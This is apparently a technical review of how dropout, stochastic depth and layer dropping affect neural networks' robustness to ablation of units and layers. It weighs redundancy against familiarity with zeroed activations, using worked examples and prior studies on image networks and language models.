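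The example also gives a lower limit on the damage. All three ablations cut the link between the unit and the input, so if the unit held the only copy of s, nothing in the rest of the network depends on s. The network's best possible output is then the constant 2, which has a mean squared error of 1, and no amount of training with noise can reduce that error. If the ablated network does better than the best uninformed guess, another part of it must carry information about s. To apply this to a real network, researchers need to establish how well it could do by guessing.

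The training loss gives some idea of which solution dropout favours. With p = 0.1 and one copy, the average loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if the network treats zeros as values, but only 0.1 if it falls back on the mean. With two copies that the downstream unit averages, the loss is 0.275, because training removes exactly one of them on 18% of passes (0.18 × 1.25) and both on 1% (0.01 × 5). Adjusting the weights and adding a constant would lower this to about 0.22, still more than twice the loss with one copy and a good fallback. With two copies and the ability to recognise a zero, the loss is 0.01. In this example, learning to handle zeros lowers the loss more than adding a second copy that the network can only average, but combining the two lowers it most. Since both reduce the loss under dropout, a network that has learned one may well have learned the other.

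### Where the example stops applying

Many real units output zero on ordinary inputs, so a downstream layer cannot assume that a zero means the unit was dropped. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 4 with equal probability, and p is 0.1. In training, ten of every eleven zeros that reach the next layer are the unit's real output, so the best response to a zero is 4/11, or about 0.36. Familiarity with dropout then lowers the damage from zero ablation only from 8 to 6.6. Setting such a unit to zero can also be a mild ablation in a network trained without dropout. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that setting groups of activations to zero did less damage than setting them to their means.

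Zero and mean ablation are also identical when a unit's average output is zero. If s had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, both would give 1 with one copy, and the comparison could not separate familiarity from redundancy. A mean close to zero may also trigger the response the network learned for zeros, because a network with smooth responses cannot react sharply to a single exact value. The comparison works best for components whose average output is large relative to its variation, which researchers can check before ablating anything.

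In the example, s is 1 or 3, and mean ablation inserts 2, a value that the unit never produces. This does no special harm because the downstream unit handles every value between 1 and 3 in the same way, but a unit with a more complicated response might respond unpredictably to 2. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defends the mean as the most general estimate of a value that the downstream part doesn't receive. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared loss if the downstream computation is linear. In most networks that computation isn't linear, and they warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes inserting a unit's most common value instead, since the activations of many units have a pronounced peak.

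Resampled values have the opposite problem, since they are realistic but can mislead the network. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that sees only two inputs, each with a different answer, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier handled the component's removal sensibly, it would give each answer a probability of 50%. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is completely certain of the wrong answer. How much worse this looks depends on the measure. The mean squared change in the probability of an answer is 0.25 for the even guess and 0.5 for random resampling, again a factor of two. Language models are usually scored by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. On that measure, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for the even guess and infinite for the confident error.

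Nonlinear networks can also use copies in ways that change the pattern of ablation results. If three units carry s and the downstream unit outputs the middle one of the three values, replacing any one unit leaves the output unchanged, because the middle value is still s. All three ablations therefore give 0. With two copies of a signal that is 1 or 3, the downstream unit could instead output the larger value, much as in Helmbold and Long's network. Zero ablation then gives 0, but mean ablation gives 0.5 and resample ablation gives 1, double the figures for averaging. Since the network has the same number of copies in both cases, we can't count the copies from the size of the damage.

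Rescaling preserves the average output of a linear model, but in a nonlinear network it can make the intact network less accurate than it was in training. In Helmbold and Long's construction with many inputs and p = 0.5, training doubles each surviving input, and the hidden units pass on a single doubled value no matter how many inputs survive. The output weights are fitted to those doubled values. Inputs are not doubled at test time, so the intact network outputs only about ½ where the correct answer is 1. After heavy dropout, the intact network is therefore not always a reliable baseline for measuring ablation damage.

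### A crossed test

A network's response to zero ablation combines the effects of familiarity and redundancy, but researchers can separate them by varying the training noise and the ablation independently. They would train networks that are as alike as possible, one without noise and three with noise that replaces activations with zeros, with means or with values from other inputs, using one type of noise per network. They would then apply the same three replacements as ablations to every network. If familiarity protects a network, the protection should appear mainly where the ablation matches the training noise. Redundancy should also reduce the damage from ablations that differ from its training noise.

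The table gives predictions for the example, assuming that s is 1 or 3, the noise acts with probability 0.1, and each network learns the best response to its own noise while treating all other values as before. Each cell gives the mean squared change with one copy before the slash and with two copies after it.

| Noise in training | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
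| None | 5 / 1.25 | 1 / 0.25 | 2 / 0.5 |
| Zeros | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0.25 | 2 / 0.5 |
| Means | 5 / 1.25 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0.5 |
| Values from other inputs | 4.81 / 1.24 | 0.81 / 0.24 | 1.62 / 0.49 |

Training on means doesn't help a network with one copy, because its output under mean ablation is already the best uninformed guess. With two copies, it can make the network fully robust to mean ablation of one copy, since the mean, 2, never occurs naturally and the downstream unit can learn to ignore it. Training on values from other inputs helps very little in either case. With one copy, a false 3 looks exactly like a real 3, so the downstream unit can only rely on every value slightly less. It learns to output 2.9 for a 3 and 1.1 for a 1, which reduces the changes under mean and resample ablation by about a fifth and the change under zero ablation by only about 4%. With two copies, the unit can rely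 almost fully on values that agree, because both are rarely false at once. When they disagree, it can't determine which one is wrong without a third copy to form a majority.

Networks therefore have a much harder time learning to cope with resample ablation than with zero ablation. If a network trained with ordinary dropout suffers less under resampling than a matched network trained without noise, familiarity with zeros probably isn't the reason. The network could have more copies of what the ablated unit computes, or the unit could play a smaller role. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would also need to ablate groups of units together and compare the results with what the network could achieve by guessing.

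For a fair comparison, the networks should have the same architecture, data and starting weights, and perform about equally well when intact. The noise should act on the same components as the ablation, at the same tokens and on a similar number of components at once. Using the same noise probability isn't enough, because in the example, setting a component to zero does five times as much damage as setting it to its mean, and so puts more pressure on the network to adapt. Each type of noise should be tested at several rates. The comparison also needs many training runs, because more than a third of Helmbold and Long's 1,000 pairs went against the overall tendency, even though the networks in each pair started from the same weights.

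A crossed test can show what training noise does to a type of network, but not why a particular released model survives an ablation. Li and Janson note that retraining a model with dropout generally changes the model. Researchers can apply all three ablations to a released model, but they cannot compare it with an otherwise identical model trained with different noise unless the developers trained one.

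## Experiments that vary dropout and then remove units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues carried out part of the crossed test by varying the amount of dropout in training and then removing units, always by zero ablation. In networks trained with dropout, removing about as many units as dropout had removed during training did little harm. Beyond that point, the effect depended on whether the network had learned a real pattern or memorised random labels.

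### True labels and shuffled labels

The researchers trained networks with dropout at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each hidden layer had 2,048 units. Some networks learned the true labels, and others learned shuffled labels, which they had to memorise because nothing in an image predicted its label. After training, the researchers set more and more units to zero in random order. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network can't generalise from shuffled labels.

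Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels both lost very little accuracy until the share of zeroed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that, the shuffled-label networks began to fail and were much more sensitive to further removals than the true-label networks. The true-label networks were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

Morcos and colleagues had expected dropout to protect a network only up to the dropout rate used in training. A memorising network with enough spare units can guard against dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others. But training encourages only as many copies as the network needs to withstand that rate, so the network still depends on its units when a researcher removes a larger fraction of them.

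A simple model shows how sharp the limit can be. Suppose a network needs 100 pieces of information to label an image correctly and stores each one in c units. If a researcher zeroes a random fraction f of the units, each piece is lost with probability f^c, so all 100 survive with probability (1 − f^c)^100.

| Share of units zeroed | All 100 pieces survive, 3 copies each | All 100 pieces survive, 6 copies each |
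|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 45% | 99% |
| 30% | 6% | 93% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 50% | Under 0.001% | 21% |

Three copies are enough to withstand dropout at a rate of 0.1 about nine times in ten, and six are enough at 0.3. In both cases, the protection drops quickly above the rate used in training, as it did in the networks with shuffled labels.

However, we would expect the same fall if the network had only learned to tolerate the amount of dropout it was trained with. With 2,048 units in a layer and p = 0.1, dropout removes 205 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Later layers could have learned to cope with roughly 205 zeros and then failed at 400 because they had never received so many. The point at which performance falls therefore doesn't show whether the network ran out of redundant copies or received more zeros than it had learned to handle.

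The shuffled labels do rule out one form of familiarity, which is having a good fallback answer. With ten digits, a network that had lost all information about an image would guess its shuffled label correctly only about one time in ten. These networks kept nearly all their accuracy, so the remaining units still carried information about individual images. That is redundancy in a broad sense, but it doesn't require exact copies. Many units could each add a little evidence for the right label, and the total would still favor that label after a tenth of them were removed.

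The result with true labels is hard to explain by either copying in response to dropout or practice with zeros. Zeroing 30% of a layer removes 614 units, which is 30 standard deviations above the average number removed by dropout at 0.1. The network trained at 0.1 had effectively never lost that many units, yet it was about as robust as the one trained at 0.3. Morcos and colleagues suggest a more general reason why networks that find a pattern withstand ablation better than networks that memorise. A pattern takes less capacity to store than a long list of unrelated cases, so a randomly chosen unit is less likely to matter, and the network may survive because it barely used the missing units.

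Two gaps limit what the experiment can show about dropout itself. First, the comparison has no network trained without dropout. The researchers did train other networks without dropout on true and shuffled MNIST labels, but these had only 512 units per layer and went through the training images 640 times instead of 5,000, so they also differ in size and training length. Second, the researchers ablated units in the dropout networks only by setting them to zero. They compared zero with mean ablation, and added random noise to every unit, only in other networks. Mean or resample ablation of the dropout networks would have shown whether their protection extended beyond the kind of disturbance used in training.

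Training can also make a network robust to zero ablation without removing any units, so this robustness is not a reliable sign that units were removed during training. Morcos and colleagues trained image networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread across a mini-batch. The networks trained with it were much more robust to zero ablation. Their units responded less selectively to single classes but carried more information about the class overall, which is consistent with the units carrying overlapping information.

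### Which units, and which inputs

Removing units at random and averaging over all inputs can make a network look less dependent on its units than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, zeroed single units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by 0.06 points.

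For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

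The cumulative curves for MNIST could hide the same kind of dependence, since they average over ten digits and random choices of units. A network may seem robust on average just because each unit matters to only a few inputs. A test of redundancy should therefore include the inputs on which a unit matters most and remove the units that matter most for those inputs.

### Dropout aimed at the most relevant units

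Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, used each unit's relevance to the correct answer both in training and in the later ablation. For each training image, their method traces the correct answer backwards through the network's positive weights and gives every unit in a layer a share of the relevance, with the shares adding up to 1. Units with larger shares are more likely to be dropped on that pass.

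If a layer has N units and a unit's share is r, the method keeps the unit with probability

1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)r / [((1 − P)N − 1)r + P]

The method always keeps a unit with no relevance, always drops one with all the relevance, and keeps one with an equal share of 1/N with probability P. Zunino and colleagues set P to 0.5 and applied the method to a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, an image network, which they fine-tuned to recognise 101 human actions in video frames. In the finished network, the most relevant unit had an average share of about 0.004, roughly 16 times an equal share. The formula drops a unit with that share on 94% of passes.

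They compared this with no dropout, standard dropout at 0.5, and curriculum dropout, which raises the dropout rate as training goes on. The figures are averages over five trained networks.

| Dropout in fine-tuning | Test accuracy | Active units out of 4,096 | Largest share of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.37% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Standard | 71.93% | 1,120 | 0.007 |
| Curriculum | 72.14% | 1,143 | 0.007 |
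| Excitation | 73.23% | 1,404 | 0.004 |

They then switched off units in the trained networks, most relevant first, least relevant first, or in random order. The probability given to the correct action fell most slowly in the networks trained with Excitation Dropout. The same held for smaller networks they trained from scratch on three sets of photographs.

Of these tests, removing the most relevant units does the least to separate the two explanations, because the ablation closely matches the training noise. The network had often been trained without exactly those units, so familiarity predicts that it would do well. The advantage under random removal is slightly more informative, because the training noise was not uniformly random. But random removal still set units to zero in the same layer where training had done so.

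Counts of active units give some evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Excitation Dropout made the network use more units and spread relevance more evenly among them. This doesn't mean that any of them are copies, since 1,404 active units could each carry different information. Having more active units also affects any comparison that removes a fixed number of them. In one illustration, Zunino and colleagues removed up to 500 of the most relevant units, which is 36% of the average number of active units after Excitation Dropout but 45% after standard dropout. They avoided this problem in their main test by removing units until they had taken out a given share of the relevance.

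The networks also differed in accuracy before any ablation, by almost four percentage points between no dropout and Excitation Dropout. Networks that are more accurate on new data tend to be more robust. Among 200 image networks that Morcos and colleagues trained without varying dropout, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Targeted dropout might therefore have increased robustness partly by producing a more accurate network. The "no dropout" version of VGG16 is also an imperfect baseline, because it started from pretrained weights and VGG16 normally includes dropout layers.

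### Redundancy measured without ablation

Researchers can look for duplicate units directly in a network's weights, where how well the network handles zeros can't affect the result. Yvinec, Cord and colleagues (2021) did this in *RED* to make image networks smaller. If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, they always produce the same activation, so one unit can replace both if its outgoing weights are set to the sum of the two units' outgoing weights.

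Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so the method first rounds each weight to a nearby peak in the distribution of its layer's weights. In ResNet-56, a residual image network, merging identical units removed none of the parameters before rounding and 58% afterwards. Rounding should seldom change the network's answer, because it changed the output scores by 0.75 on average, while the gap between the two highest scores averaged 10.43. Also merging similar units raised the total removed to 78%, and then simplifying the convolutions raised it to 85%.

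Yvinec and colleagues then retrained the network with different dropout rates on its last layer, ten times each. They thought dropout might reduce duplication by making the network use its weights better. Instead, the average share of parameters they could remove by merging identical units rose considerably, though it varied a lot between runs. The increase shrank when they also merged similar units and disappeared after the final step.

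This is weak evidence that dropout can create duplicates. Dropout may have made already similar units more alike, so that rounding turned more of them into exact matches without much changing the number that a looser criterion would merge. Much of the duplication also seems to come from other parts of training, since the ordinary network already had so many mergeable units.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties. A unit is prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. The paper shows by construction that a network can have either property without the other, so removing one of two duplicate units can still change the output.

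Suppose a unit carries a signal u, and the output is u. A researcher can enlarge the network by adding a second unit that carries an unrelated signal v and has an outgoing weight of zero. The new unit is prunable but not redundant. Alternatively, the researcher can add a second copy of u and give the two copies weights of 5 and −4, so the output is still 5u − 4u = u. The two copies are redundant, but neither is prunable, because removing the first changes the output to −4u and removing the second changes it to 5u.

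Dropout discourages the second arrangement. For u = 1 and p = 0.1, the penalty on squared weights in a linear model is (25 + 16)/9, or about 4.6, compared with 0.06 for two weights of one half. Dropout could therefore make a network more robust without adding copies, by making it rely more evenly on copies it would have had anyway. Those copies would be real and would help the network keep working after ablation.

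Casper and colleagues measured prunability and redundancy in trained networks of different widths. To measure prunability, they removed random units until the network's answer had changed on 20% of test images. To measure redundancy, they calculated how many components were needed to reproduce 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, and counted the remaining units as redundant. In most of their experiments, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units, or both.

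They trained versions of AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with no explicit regularisation, with dropout, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with altered copies of the training images, and with all three methods together. None of these had more than a modest effect on how the two properties grew with width. This is some evidence against a large effect of dropout on redundancy, but they compared trends across network sizes, not the damage from particular ablations.

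The starting weights mattered more. With one common method of setting them, wider networks became much more resistant to random removal, while the correlations between their units rose only slightly. With another method, resistance rose far less but the units became much more correlated. None of these networks had been trained with dropout, so robustness to ablation and redundancy can diverge even in ordinary training, and the network that withstands more removals may have fewer overlapping units.

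### Earlier work on faulty units

Engineers were training networks with random faults more than twenty years before dropout, to keep hardware reliable when components failed. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* credits the idea to Séquin and Clay (1990) and reports that training with intermittent, random faults can greatly increase fault tolerance. It also finds that networks don't tolerate losing units by default, and that their tolerance depends partly on their starting state.

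In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro trained networks whose hidden units had outputs between −1 and 1, and a faulty unit's output changed sign. This fault is harder to detect than a zero because, if a unit normally outputs values close to −1 or 1, the wrong value looks just like a correct value for another input. In this respect, the fault resembles resample ablation. The networks had to reproduce which of several inputs was active, using a layer of 30 unreliable units. Those trained with more faults performed better when tested with faults.

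The tests used the same kind of fault as the training, so performance alone doesn't separate redundancy from familiarity with that fault. But Judd and Munro also compared the patterns of hidden activations that different inputs produced. As the fault rate in training rose towards 0.5, these patterns became more different, both on average and for the closest pair, in results averaged over 100 networks with different starting weights at each rate. When two patterns differ in many units, a few faults can't easily turn one into the other. The increased difference is therefore direct evidence that training noise can produce a redundant code, although the noise here was reversed signs, not dropout.

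A network should need more redundancy to tolerate reversed signs than zeros, because correcting a wrong value by majority takes three copies. In coding theory, any two patterns must differ in at least three places for the network to correct one reversed unit. Two places are enough if the network can tell which unit failed, as it can when a unit that never outputs zero on its own is set to zero. Dropout may therefore teach a network to keep fewer copies than noise that inserts plausible wrong values would.

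Judd and Munro also found a network that kept three copies of each signal. Its six unreliable units were in two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group failed at a time. Each group learned to carry one signal, so a majority of its units was always right. However, the network needed an additional layer of two reliable units to read this code, because, as they show, a single layer of weights can't decode it correctly under these faults. A network can thus contain enough copies to survive a fault and still fail because its later layers can't use them.

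Protecting a network against one kind of fault may not protect it against another. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a network that outputs the sum of a small set of weights selected by the input. When they increased generalisation, so that similar inputs shared more weights, the network became less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their limit.

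Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If two weights of 0.5 produce an output of 1, removing one changes the output by 0.5, and so does fixing one at 1. If ten weights of 0.1 produce the same output, removing one changes it by only 0.1, but fixing one at 1 changes it by 0.9. Spreading a computation over many parts therefore protects it from the removal of a part but not from large wrong values.

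Other early work also found that setting a unit's output to zero does comparatively little harm. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, note that a failed hidden unit can cause much larger errors than one whose output goes to zero. *The Faulty Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks with Hard-Limiting Activation Function* finds that faults that fix a value at zero do less harm than those that fix it at another level. These networks were small and very different from modern language models, but the results still make it risky to infer general fault tolerance from robustness to zero ablation.

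### Language models that differ in dropout

The language models that Liu and colleagues trained are well suited to the missing test. They pretrained BERT models without dropout and with dropout at 0.1, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters without dropout and with dropout at 0.3. They also trained the larger Pythia model with dropout at 0.15. They wanted to know whether dropout still helps when a model is trained on each text only once, and found that it doesn't.

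The models without dropout predicted held-out text better. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, the BERT models pretrained without dropout answered questions about a passage more accurately and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only at the beginning of training gave worse results than using none. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

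Liu and colleagues then tested whether the BERT models stored facts differently by trying to edit those facts. MEND edits facts by changing the weights of the network's MLPs. With enough pretraining, it succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant across five runs. ReFT leaves the original weights alone and learns a small change to the activations in several layers. It worked about equally well in both models.

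They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. If MEND changed one copy and missed another, the old answer could survive. ReFT might avoid this problem because it acts on the residual stream, where the contributions of several copies may already be combined. But the editing results don't establish that the copies exist. A fact could also be harder to edit because it is spread across many weights without being duplicated, or because the model trained with dropout is slightly worse in general.

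Ablating the models that Liu and colleagues released could test the idea more directly. Models of the same type and size share an architecture, training data and training procedure but differ in dropout. Researchers could apply zero, mean and resample ablation to the same components in each model and measure how much the loss rises. As in the crossed test, if models trained with dropout do better only under zero ablation, that would point to familiarity with zeroed units, since multiple copies should help under all three.

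The models trained with dropout for only the first 35% of training could be a useful comparison, because they then trained for a long time without dropout's zeros and may have lost any special response to them. If they were still more robust than models that never had dropout, researchers could check whether this was true only when ablated units were set to zero or also with the other replacements.

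A fair test would need to account for the higher loss that models trained with dropout have before any ablation, since they may have less performance to lose. Comparing the larger Pythia model's three dropout rates would help show whether robustness changes steadily with the rate or just follows the quality of the intact model. Ordinary dropout rarely removes a whole component, so researchers should also zero scattered activations at the rate used in training, to check that the models learned to handle that noise.

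## Experiments that vary layer dropping and then delete layers

Skipping a block during training is the same operation as deleting it afterwards, so layer dropping should prepare a network for deleted layers better than ordinary dropout prepares it for lost units. But residual image networks trained without layer dropping don't break when they lose a layer either, so this preparation doesn't explain most of the robustness.

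### Deleting one block at a time

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, without stochastic depth, and then deleted each block in turn. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on the error. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution of the image data, and deleting one of these raised the error only modestly. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, behaved similarly, though deleting its downsampling blocks did more harm.

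They also deleted layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces the data it receives. Deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, which is 10% on ten classes. After a deletion in VGG, the next layer receives an earlier layer's output instead of the input it was trained to read, whereas a block in a residual network still receives the running sum with one term missing. VGG's drop in accuracy shows how much the running sum matters, but not whether the blocks of a residual network duplicate each other.

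Veit and colleagues then repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient, and the improvement seemed to be confined to the downsampling blocks. Nearly all the robustness to losing one block was already present in a network that had never run with a block missing, so familiarity with missing blocks can't explain it.

Stochastic depth apparently helped the network tolerate the deletion of downsampling blocks, which would otherwise have done harm. In the 54-block network of Huang and colleagues, these are blocks 19 and 37, which training skips on 18% and 34% of updates under their usual schedule. Deleting a block elsewhere harmed the ordinary network so little that stochastic depth had almost nothing to improve. A test that removes one block at a time therefore can't measure how much layer dropping helps against heavier damage.

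Networks trained with and without layer dropping also differ in error before any layers are deleted. Huang and colleagues reported an error of 5.25% with stochastic depth and 6.41% without it, so a fair comparison should measure how much deleting layers increases the error, as well as the final error.

### Counting paths through the network

Veit and colleagues explain the robustness by the number of routes from input to output. With two blocks and an input y, a residual network outputs

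y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

Data can enter or bypass each block, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting a block removes the half that pass through it. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it.

Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2^44 of the original 2^54 paths, about a thousandth (the paper gives a millionth, but 2^10 is 1,024). This raised the error from 6.1% to about 20%. The error rose smoothly with the number of randomly deleted blocks, and performance had dropped severely by the time 20 were gone. The paper compares this to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, because an ensemble also gets gradually worse as it loses members.

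Short paths seem to matter most. The gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each weight, weakened with every block it passed through. Almost all of it came from paths that enter between 5 and 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. Deletion spares many of these. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the share of x-block paths that survives is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For n = 54, this gives:

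| Blocks deleted | 5-block paths left | 10-block paths left | 17-block paths left | All paths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

The number of paths is a poor measure of redundancy. Deleting any block halves the number of paths, but deleting a downsampling block does more harm than deleting one of its neighbours. Adding a block that always outputs zero would double the number of paths without adding any computation. The paths also aren't separate predictions: f₂ is nonlinear, so its response to y + f₁(y) doesn't split into one part for y and another for f₁(y).

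To check that short paths are enough for training, Veit and colleagues trained another network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active on each mini-batch. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. This is a strong form of layer dropping, so the network would have been a good control for deleting many blocks, but they reported its error only with all blocks in place.

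### Redundant blocks or small corrections?

A network can still classify correctly after losing a block because other blocks compute the same thing, or because the block changed the running sum only slightly. Suppose the correct class's score leads the next highest by 3, and each deleted block reduces the lead by 0.2. After ten deletions the correct class still leads by 1, but after twenty it trails by 1 and the answer is wrong. If the lead varies between images, the error will rise smoothly as more blocks are deleted, even if no two blocks share any information. Veit and colleagues found such a smooth rise.

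They also swapped random pairs of blocks in the trained network, leaving the downsampling blocks in place, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. Neither ordinary training nor stochastic depth changes the order of the blocks, so this tolerance can't come from training on reordered blocks. They reported the test only for the ordinary network. Running it on both kinds of network would show whether stochastic depth also protects against reordering.

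A network whose blocks each make a small correction would tolerate reordering even if every block did something different. Suppose one block adds 1 to the running sum and the next adds 10% of whatever it receives. An input of 10 becomes 11 and then 12.1. In the opposite order it becomes 11 and then 12, a change of only 0.1, because both corrections are still made and each block's input is only slightly different. Deleting either block removes one correction and gives 11, a change of 1.1.

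Language models show the same difference. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Swapping did less harm than deletion in the middle of the models. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (*Transformer Layers as Painters*, 2024) report that pretrained transformers can handle some kinds of problem with layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel (where several layers receive the same input). In the example, running both blocks in parallel gives 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, which is also close to the normal result.

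This evidence fits the idea that each block makes a small correction at least as well as it fits redundancy. As with single units, deleting blocks in pairs would help distinguish the two explanations, since the effects of small, unrelated corrections should roughly add up. Researchers would need to measure changes in the output scores, because the error rate changes only when the correct answer no longer has the highest score.

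### Where layer dropping makes a large difference

Training with layer dropping matters much more when researchers delete many layers. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, used the same type of 110-layer network and the same images as Veit and colleagues. They deleted each block alone, ranked the blocks by the damage, and skipped the least important ones together. In the network trained with stochastic depth, skipping 20 blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points, and skipping 36 left accuracy at 81.51%.

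Korol and colleagues compared a network trained with stochastic depth to an ordinarily trained one, using 500 different sets of skipped blocks. The stochastic-depth network was much more resilient on average, though they show this in a graph without exact figures for the ordinary network. The choice of blocks also mattered a great deal. With 37 blocks skipped, the best and worst sets differed by 49.61 points. They ranked the blocks on the test images, so their figures for the chosen sets are probably somewhat optimistic.

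This makes it hard to compare their figures directly with those of Veit and colleagues. The network trained with stochastic depth had an error rate of about 18% with 36 chosen blocks deleted, while the ordinary network had about 20% with ten random blocks deleted. Some of that difference comes from the training and some from choosing which blocks to delete.

Fan and colleagues found a similar benefit in transformers. They trained a 16-layer language model with a LayerDrop rate of 0.2 and then removed every other layer. The remaining eight layers had a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A model trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same kind of removal, though they again show this only as a curve. Further training of the shortened LayerDrop model improved its perplexity only to 20.56, so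 the eight layers already worked well together.

At a drop rate of 0.2, training removes 3.2 of the 16 layers on average, and half or more on only 0.7% of passes. The shortened model had therefore lost far more layers than it usually did in training. Fan and colleagues note that networks generally tolerate more pruning than their drop rate would suggest, but that a higher rate gives better results when pruning will remove most layers. Familiarity and redundancy both predict this benefit, because a higher rate makes heavy losses more common in training and also puts more pressure on the network to keep copies.

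### Deleting the second half of a language model

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report the largest differences. They continued training Meta's Llama 2 models with a drop rate that rose from zero in the first layer to 0.1 in the last. They then took the model's answer from the middle layer, which amounts to deleting the second half.

| Model and test | Original, intact | Original, half deleted | LayerSkip, intact | LayerSkip, half deleted |
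|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 1,900 | 4.30 | 8.12 |
| 13 billion parameters, Wikipedia perplexity | 3.97 | 507 | 3.98 | 10.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, NaturalQuestions (open-ended questions) | 25.1% | 0.06% | 23.2% | 4.07% |
| 13 billion parameters, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 55.2% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 52.9% |

Layer dropping alone can't have exposed the model to this deletion during training. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and training dropped each of the last 16 with a probability of at most 0.1, so the chance of dropping all 16 at once was below 10^-16. But LayerSkip also adds an early exit loss, which trains the model to predict the next token directly from its intermediate layers. In the original model, the final stage that turns activations into predictions had only received the output of the last layer. The early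 exit loss trained it to use the outputs of earlier layers too, as it must after the deletion.

Elhoushi and colleagues tested layer dropping and the early exit loss separately while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. Without either method, perplexity at the middle layer rose sharply when they trained on more text. The early exit loss prevented this rise, and layer dropping reduced it. Layer dropping therefore helps, but the difference between 1,900 and 8.12 reflects both methods combined, plus 52 billion more tokens of training than the original model had.

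The first halves of the original models may contain information about the next token in a form that the final stage can't read, so their high perplexity doesn't show that they contain little of it. Deleting the end of a model therefore tests both whether the remaining activations are informative and whether the final stage can read them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses the problem of readability by training a small translator for each layer.

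### Why the results differ

The share of the network deleted explains much of the apparent conflict. One block is under 2% of a 54-block network, and losing it does so little harm that layer dropping can hardly reduce the damage. Korol and colleagues skipped 37% to 67% of the blocks, and Fan and colleagues removed half the layers. Deletions that large can do serious harm to an ordinary network. Depth matters for the same reason, since one layer in a 12-layer model usually contributes more to the output than one in a 48-layer model. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust.

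The choice of which layers to remove also matters. Fan and colleagues found that removing consecutive layers did more harm than removing every other one, and that removing the first or last half was particularly harmful. In the residual image networks, a random set of ten blocks would include at least one of the two downsampling blocks about a third of the time. Korol and colleagues never skipped these blocks, which may partly explain why their results were better than those of Veit and colleagues.

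How harmful a deletion appears can depend on the measure used. Removing half the layers of the original 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 multiplied its perplexity by 128 but lowered its MMLU score by only six points, still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question needs only one token from a few possibilities. In an open-ended answer, the model chooses each token from thousands, and one error can spoil the rest.

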